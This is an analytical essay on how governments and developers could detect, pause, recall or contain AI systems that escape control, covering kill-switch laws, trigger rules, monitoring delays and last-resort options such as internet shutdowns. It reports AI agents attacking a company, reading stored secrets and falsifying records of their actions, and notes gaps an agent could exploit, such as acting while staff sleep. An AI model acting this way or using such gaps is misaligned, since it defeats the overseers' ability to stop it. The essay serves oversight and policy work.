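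On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, had named the Chip Security Act as one of three candidates. None of the three was law yet. Even if the act passes, regulators could choose a weaker check than signal timing. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill also allows "periodic" inspections, which owners might anticipate in time to move their chips. A good location check would tell responders which country's authorities could reach the machines, though it would not stop an escaped or stolen model.

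### RAND's last-resort options

If copies had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more destructive measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets.

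The military would create a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* by exploding nuclear warheads far above the ground. The pulse induces sudden voltages in electronics below. Its field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which induces 500 volts in even a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components. But each explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

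The pulse might also fail to disable the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, so people could lose electricity and communications while the AI kept some of its computers. The pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

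*Shutting down the internet* could keep an AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. There are three main ways to attempt it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks exchange announcements about which addresses they can reach. If every large backbone operator withdrew its announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, which would have to gain control of almost all of them at the same time.
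- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the hardware.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, and a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in the time available.

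Each method would do enormous harm to banking, public safety and other services that depend on the internet. None would remove the AI from machines it was already on, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

*AI tools sent against the rogue system* would do less damage. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the system and delete it. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers, which is less of an obstacle now than when he wrote because models such as Mythos 5 already have this skill. A hunter/killer could also run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the machines it could steal.

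Keeping the hunter AI under human control is the harder requirement. Restrictions might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system, but without them it could become a second one. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to clean up after other measures have contained the rogue system, because AI tools don't immediately cut off the power, chips and networks it needs.

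These assessments are theoretical, and nobody can safely test the pulse or a worldwide shutdown. Still, all three options are doubtful enough that no developer should treat them as a backup for its own off switch. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution and that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. If other countries had already agreed what to do, they could act together on particular networks and data centres, and the United States would have less reason to take drastic action alone.

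Governments would also have to identify what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then, the agents were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. That delay is realistic. In July 2026, nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were involved.

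### Matching the response to the incident

There are many steps between closing one account and shutting down the internet. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, sorts them into three classes. The classes apply to incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. Where regaining control would be impossible, he recommends changing infrastructure beforehand to make it possible, for instance by ensuring that people can always physically shut down power plants. The framework also separates hostile AI from accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow.

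| Class | When it applies | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures at a single data centre, at most, are enough | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools sent against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | The danger justifies restricting critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
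| 2 | The danger justifies shutting down critical infrastructure widely | Cutting off power and industrial production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. They act automatically, and people can reset them quickly once the systems have stopped reacting to one another. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. Because a hostile AI adapts to what responders do, he recommends deliberate escalation against it, with more senior officials approving each step. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

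Under this scheme, OpenAI's response to the July intrusion would be Class 0, because the company could stop the agents itself. The step up to Class 1 is large. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre will probably involve many of them, so responders may have little chance to try an intermediate response.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the AI has done about as much harm to society as those measures would. This guards against overreaction, but the harm done so far is a poor guide to an AI that is still spreading. A copy that escaped an hour ago may have hurt nobody and still be more dangerous than a harmful accident that is already ending. For Class 2, he instead compares the cost of the response with the threat, which is the better test for every class. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates an incident's severity separately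 from its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. A new escape could rate low on severity but high on persistence, which would give responders good reason to act before the severity rose.

Containing the system stops it from spreading and doing more harm, but the incident can start again if responders reconnect the networks while copies remain. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give much more certainty, but he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage were already close to existential. The longer the search for remaining copies takes, the more the shutdown costs.

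Societies can reduce the harm from a drastic shutdown by preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one, and that a hostile AI would have more reason to expect it. He acknowledges that his framework leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, and that it barely covers international coordination. The second gap is serious because copies on foreign servers are among the hardest to reach.

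### Early withdrawal and late containment

When Anthropic recalled Fable 5, most customers could switch to another model. But shutting down a cloud region would interrupt every business that depends on it, including those that never used the model. Gruetzemacher expects digital outages lasting several days to break supply chains and cause severe shortages, and he thinks Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

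This difference means that a recall can be worthwhile even when a disaster is unlikely. If a recall would reliably prevent the need for containment, it pays for itself when

chance that waiting leads to containment > cost of recall ÷ cost of containment

Suppose a recall costs $100 million and shutting down several cloud regions costs $50 billion. The recall is worthwhile if the chance of needing that shutdown without it is above 0.2%. If recalls prevent only half of such shutdowns, the threshold is 0.4%. These amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that late containment fails. Including it would strengthen the case for acting early.

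The developer may weigh a recall very differently, because it and its customers pay for most of an early recall, while the public pays for most of a late containment. If the developer bears the full $100 million cost of the recall but would bear only 1% of the $50 billion, it breaks even only when the chance of disaster reaches 20%. At a 5% chance, a recall would clearly be worthwhile for society, but the company that has to order it would expect to lose money.

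## Triggers agreed in advance

A company that expects to lose money on a recall has a reason to wait for better evidence, and early evidence of a defection will usually leave room for doubt. One remedy is to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough. A *trigger* is evidence, specified in advance, that starts a planned response.

People agree on triggers in advance mainly because a crisis leaves little time to decide. In June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets between an alert and the first stop. Nobody can settle in a few hours how to weigh a harm that hasn't happened against a product earning money now. People who settled this a year earlier only have to check whether the agreed evidence has appeared.

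The people who must decide whether to stop a model during a crisis tend to have the most to lose by stopping it. Researchers have spent months on the model, and executives answer to investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI. Investors who dislike warnings would presumably object even more to a recall. People who write a trigger well in advance don't yet know whose project it will stop.

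People may also agree more readily to a condition than to an immediate halt. Someone who thinks that no model will ever attack its developer should expect to lose nothing by promising to withdraw one that does. Holden Karnofsky once made a similar argument for conditional pauses in AI development, which he hoped people who didn't share his estimates of the risk would also support. Readers quote the passage in the comments on his later post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

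A way to stop something is of little use if nobody feels responsible for using it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although a means of stopping it was available in 340 of those. A database of harms will overstate how often people fail to act, but 340 is still a large number of cases.

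### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a developer adopts this rule. If monitoring shows an agent using a password that nobody gave it, the security lead on duty has 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise staff end every run of that model. If the lead doesn't answer, software ends the runs.

The rule covers the five things a complete trigger must specify: the evidence, who judges it, the deadline, the action, and what happens if nobody answers.

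The evidence should be something the model did, because its aims are much harder to establish. A log can show that an agent used a password nobody gave it, but not that the agent is scheming. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July attack, and people still disagree about how to describe the agents' aims. Redwood Research's policy of shutting down a model caught trying to escape requires strong evidence of a deliberate attempt. That is a sensible standard for retiring a model permanently, but too demanding for a first pause. The log also has to be one that the model can't edit, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

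Whoever judges the evidence should not be in charge of the work that would stop, and should know enough to interpret what they see. When OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of June 27, they advised letting the run continue. People can also disagree about whose judgement counts, which Perez considers the main issue in the June dispute over Fable 5. Nobody had agreed beforehand whether Anthropic, Amazon's researchers or the government would make the final judgement on the model's safety.

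Without a deadline, an investigation can continue for as long as somebody has another question. The deadline should depend on how little time the model would need to do serious damage, which may be an hour or two for a skilled hacking agent. It shouldn't depend on how long a thorough investigation takes, because staff can finish investigating after the pause.

The agreed action has to specify its scope. At OpenAI in July, "stop the model" could have meant several things, from ending one set of test runs to shutting down every related checkpoint, and the company took ten days to get from the first of these to the last.

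Whether work continues or stops by default matters most at night and on holidays. If it continues when nobody answers, an agent trying to keep running has an incentive to act while staff are asleep, or to interfere with the system that wakes them. If work stops, the agent gains nothing by interfering with that system, but a faulty phone network can end a legitimate experiment.

A developer should also write down what has to be true before the model restarts. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

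### When an alarm justifies stopping

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping would avert if it is, and C the cost of stopping. On average, withdrawing the model is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose L is $500 billion and C is $2 billion. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%, so the developer should withdraw the model even if the chance that the alarm is real is only one in 250. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

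The next step is to estimate p, and people often get this wrong because real cases are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the cases a monitor examines are real defections. The monitor catches 80% of these, and it also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real and the monitor catches 80. It also raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. An alarm is therefore real with probability

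80 ÷ (80 + 999) = 7.4%

So more than nine in ten alarms from a monitor that seems quite accurate are false. But the 7.4% chance that an alarm is real is still about 18 times the threshold. Acting on an alarm averts an expected loss of $37 billion (7.4% of $500 billion), which is clearly worth spending $2 billion.

The false-alarm rate has a large effect on p, although in this example it doesn't change the decision.

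| False alarms among harmless cases | Total alarms per 100,000 cases | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 180 | 44% |
| 1% | 1,079 | 7.4% |
| 10% | 10,070 | 0.8% |

The developer should keep stopping the model in response to alarms until false alarms reach nearly 20% of harmless cases. Few managers would accept this during a crisis. They would remember that the last dozen alarms were false and correctly conclude that this one probably is too, but they should still stop the model.

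These are society's costs. A developer that would bear only 1% of the loss has a threshold of 40%. If it works out the rule during an incident, using its own costs, it will ignore an alarm that has a 7.4% chance of being real.

### If the possible loss is enormous

A large enough L justifies stopping at every alarm, however weak, but it also justifies stopping when there is no alarm. In the example, the monitor raises no alarm in 98,921 cases, and 20 of those are real defections, so the chance of a defection without an alarm is about 0.02%. If L is above roughly $10 trillion, the threshold falls below 0.02%, and the developer should withdraw the model whether or not there is an alarm. Ten trillion dollars is less than a tenth of annual world output, and many people in AI safety worry about much larger losses.

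Part of the answer is that L is the loss that stopping this model now would avert, not the size of the worst imaginable catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a real defection at this stage has a 1% chance of leading to it, and withdrawing the model halves that chance. L is then $100 trillion × 0.01 × 0.5, or $500 billion. Using the full $100 trillion would mean assuming that every early defection ends in disaster unless people stop it, and that stopping it always works.

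C is also easy to underestimate, because a needless withdrawal makes people less willing to act next time. Suppose each one lowers the chance that people respond to a later, real alarm by one percentage point. If failing to respond loses $500 billion, that adds $5 billion to C and raises the threshold from 0.4% to 1.4%. Disruption to hospitals or power companies that depend on the model would raise the threshold further.

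These corrections don't remove the objection entirely, because someone may make them and still believe that L is in the tens of trillions. That person should reasonably conclude that the developer shouldn't run the model at all, and should argue this before the release. A trigger is for people who have decided that running the model is acceptable as long as nothing alarming happens.

For most alarms, a smaller action is better. Pausing one experiment for an hour causes little disruption, so a developer can do it for every serious alarm and use the time to investigate. Withdrawal can wait for the result, provided the investigation is good enough. If investigators correctly clear 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly clear 10% of the real ones, 0.8% of the alarms they clear will be real. That is still twice the 0.4% threshold, so restarting the model would be a mistake. Restarting is worthwhile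 only if they wrongly clear fewer than about 5% of real alarms. That is hard to achieve in a hurry, especially if a hostile model has been tampering with the records they are reading.

### Acting before anyone knows who did it

A trigger can also fail because it requires the attacker to be identified first. In RAND's crisis exercise, the players did not know throughout the first round that AI agents were behind the cyberattack. A government's response depends heavily on who the attacker is, because it can threaten or negotiate with a foreign state but would have to cut off a rogue model's computers and networks. If the government waits until it is sure, it may miss the week when cutting them off would have been easiest.

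In July, Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably its own. Any developer running hacking agents could shorten such a delay by agreeing in advance that, if someone reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, it will pause any of its own agents that could have done it and check their network records the same day.

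Uncertainty about the source lowers p for each developer, but often leaves it above the threshold. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to be the source of an attack that threatens a $500 billion loss. Each has a 10% chance of being responsible, far above the 0.4% threshold. If all ten stop at a cost of $2 billion each, they spend $20 billion to avert a $500 billion loss. Each developer would still find it hard to stop first, because nine of the ten will have stopped unnecessarily.

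### Three schemes compared

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts is the most complete trigger a developer has published. The other two schemes in the table are proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows its method from intelligence agencies, which use lists of warning signs to judge how close a threat is. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, covers cases in which a developer finds that a model has dangerous abilities.

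| | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Institute's warning levels | Coordinated pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary | How many incidents have occurred, where, and how serious they are | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Who judges | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | The developer or an outside auditor, depending on the version |
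| Deadline | 30 minutes | None | None in the basic scheme |
| Action | Pause the activity | None attached to a level | The developer pauses related work, and so do the others |
| If nobody answers | Automatic shutdown of evaluations, in development as of August 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's rule is strong because it requires staff to pause unless they can show "conclusively" that nothing is wrong. On June 27, responders already knew that agents were moving through the network, so they could hardly have called the alert a false alarm. Under the later rule, they would probably have had to pause the run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

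The 30 minutes staff have to decide are only part of the delay. OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging something. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour, or longer if the detectors are slow to notice. Even an hour would have been much shorter than the delay on July 19, when the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert.

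The rule covers only training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. On August 7, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by its next model, Astra. It has announced no comparable deadline for withdrawing a public model, which would be far more disruptive than delaying a research team's work. OpenAI is working on a wider set of triggers, with a response for each level of severity. The behaviours that would require staff to escalate include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on other companies' security.

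The Institute for Security and Technology uses seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, to define a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests, at Level 2 in isolated cases in real use, and at Level 3 in a consistent pattern of such cases. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

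The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But it combined several of the signs, included attempts to hide what the agents had done, and harmed a real company, which suggests Level 4. A developer that had agreed to pause at Level 3 could have argued either way about whether the pause applied, and would have had a strong incentive to argue for Level 1. The levels are more useful for giving policymakers a general picture of the danger, which is closer to what the Institute for Security and Technology intended. The institute left specific responses to later publications.

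A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and coordinated pausing is meant to solve this problem. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In stronger versions, developers sign an agreement, use the same auditor, or have a legal duty to pause. Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising but warn that competitors who agree to stop work together may break antitrust law.

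A defection could also trigger the same scheme. If one company's model attacks its operators, similarly built models at other companies may have the same fault, so their developers have reason to check before continuing. The companies did not do this in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but every company will be tempted to believe this about its own models.

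In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that these proposals concern how fast companies develop new models and don't settle how anyone would stop a model already in use.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

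A trigger is useful only if people keep to it. The best-known case of a developer dropping such a commitment involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, the policy contained "if-then" promises: if a model reached a certain level of capability, certain safeguards had to be in place, and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

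In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable states.

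The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), puts most weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic now promises to delay its own work in only two situations, both involving a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, and the second is when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has to match. Elsewhere it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

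In the formula's terms, Anthropic is arguing that L is small when a developer stops alone. In the earlier example, withdrawing the model removed half the chance of a catastrophe. If it removed only 2% of that chance, because rivals' models kept the danger almost as high, L would fall to $20 billion and the threshold would rise to 10%. An alarm with a 7.4% chance of being real would no longer justify stopping. But the argument is much stronger for pausing research into new capabilities than for recalling a model that has attacked its operators. A recall removes the danger from that particular model whatever rivals do, and the developer can keep working with an older one.

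Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to pause or adopt very expensive safeguards. On February 10, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. This looks convenient, although Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was much of what crossing the old threshold would have required.

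Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for rivals who didn't follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter quoted this passage and recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. Another commenter argued that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they "can simply change the commitment any time".

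The text at least partly supports Karnofsky on the exception. Williams and Freund note that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people who relied on the policy seem to have missed it. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, because breaking a public promise would at least have caused a scandal.

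Anthropic changed the policy in a calm period, through its normal procedure, and gave its reasons publicly. That is better than ignoring a trigger in a crisis. But it also shows that setting a trigger early protects it only from the pressures of a crisis. Competition had been building for two and a half years, and the company that made the promise could also withdraw it.

### OpenAI pauses its training

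Six months later, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, did lead to a slowdown. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, after tests and expert assessments of Astra, the company "cannot rule out" that the model has a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A White House official said that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

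On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs with Astra were waiting until they met the new security standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns.

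OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to take a burdensome step itself. Anthropic had found that ambiguous evidence made a weak case for asking the whole industry to act, although it says it also adopted safeguards in doubtful cases. A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" avoids some of the problems of ambiguous thresholds, because the company acts when in doubt. But it will also go off more often as models improve, and a company that has to pause every few months may want to rewrite it.

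It is hard to say how much the written commitment contributed to the pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, and the company needed to rebuild parts of its research network anyway. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI also chose what to pause and when to resume. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and OpenAI has since released Astra. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay of a few weeks under a rule it wrote itself, but weaker evidence that one would accept a recall that took away its main product for months.

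The commitment also concerned Astra's capabilities, and Astra had not attacked anyone. A research model had, but OpenAI had published no comparable trigger for that model. The company began adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan only after the attack.

### Whether any framework covers a running model

Perez claims more broadly that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model already running. He bases this on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on an older Microsoft standard. The claim is largely right for the three AI developers, which promise to delay or withhold a model's development or deployment. Anthropic's "strongly consider pausing" could include a model already in use, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

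However, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, including xAI's, which Perez did not include in the comparison. In the June 2026 version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if letting it run would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, until it has a more targeted response. This provides for halting a running model, so Perez's claim is too broad. Some companies have also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, under which they promise to withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its risks unacceptable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also halts running models in research, although the company announced it separately from its Preparedness Framework and has yet to say how the rule will fit into it.

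Perez is closer to right if a trigger has to be complete. xAI names an action but describes the evidence that would prompt it only in general terms. It sets no deadline and doesn't say who decides or what happens if nobody does. The word "may" also lets xAI keep the system running after concluding that the risk is unjustified. If one of its public models acted against its operators, staff would have to work all of this out during the incident.

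## Who may order a shutdown

If a developer won't stop a dangerous model, or takes too long to decide, a government may want to issue a *stop order*, a binding instruction from a public authority to restrict or shut down an AI system. When US officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, they had no law written for that purpose, so they used export controls. The order worked, but people argued for weeks about whether it was legal and whether the evidence justified it.

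### Four questions about stopping anything

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a matter of building a good enough switch. He asks four questions about any system that somebody may need to stop:

1. What can people stop, how quickly, and what harm could the stop itself do?
2. Who may order the stop or carry it out, and who may contest it?
3. What evidence justifies it?
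4. Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence?

Anyone may stop an escalator by pressing one button, and they need no training to see and judge the danger. A chemical plant is harder to stop. Cutting the power in the middle of a reaction can cause the accident the operators were trying to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. A halted train endangers the one behind it, so if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, a modern train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop. AI agents can combine all of these difficulties, and they may also work against the people trying to stop them.

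Government agencies can already stop dangerous activity in other industries, but some can act much faster than others. A US workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can't close the site, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without going to court, and in March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the model's second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. Even so, the agency hesitated, and China grounded the aircraft two days earlier. The 737 MAX could fly again only after operators had made the changes the agency specified. A recall of a hostile AI model would need a similar power, so that officials could act on early evidence and the model couldn't return until somebody had shown that the problem was gone.

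An AI agent can keep running after it is stopped at any single point. Perez lists six places where people can intervene, which several companies may control: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's software, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Cutting off the model doesn't stop programs it has already started, and if a cloud company shuts down the software's server, somebody can start the software on another. Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. When a computer worm called Conficker spread in 2008, the companies and internet bodies that contained it had to rely on goodwill. One participant recalled that their coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

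### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of past incidents also recorded who stopped the system when it was stopped. He began with 1,480 records from the AI Incident Database and used 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez then removed 187 cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Somebody or something had stopped the system in 241 of the remaining 1,213 cases, or about 20%.

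| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Agencies and courts together made 99 of the 241 stops. Perez also examined 632 cases where a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which act on their own. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving them. The overall figures seem to support new legal powers, but a power to stop an agent is of little use unless someone has built a way to do it.

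The classifications are fairly rough. In 80% of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five. One of his rules counts deepfakes and similar content as a lack of legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main problem with deepfakes is that nobody can filter them reliably would get a very different total.

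The bigger limitation is that the database contains hardly any early defections. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Perez's second study surveys forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements: two from China, two from South Korea, and one each from the European Union, Vietnam and California. Three of these provide for stopping a system in operation, and the other four deal with services or licences. The list understates what governments can do, because Perez left out general laws that also cover AI and says the list is probably incomplete. For example, California suspended the permits of Cruise's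 driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and the June directive used export law. But officials who rely on a law written for another purpose are also bound by its limits.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a stop order is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, to issue the order.

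The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, block a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or disabling one of its abilities, but could issue rules that require none of them. The bill calls these a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", close to the term that O'Brien, Ee and Williams used in 2023. One of the measures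 is moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version, so regulators could set rules for fallback models.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
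- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The power applies only after an incident, but that need not be too late, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. A model that hides a single action from its monitors would qualify, and people are unlikely to see a defection much earlier than that. The bill is weaker on evidence from testing, which it excludes. If tests showed that a model would probably resist shutdown, the Secretary would have to wait until it did so in ordinary use.

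The clause on unintended goals is also very broad. Read literally, it might cover an agent that deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood a request to tidy up. Most large developers will have had incidents like this, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find one. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over some lost files. However, the Secretary decides what is proportionate, and a court reviews that decision only after the order is made.

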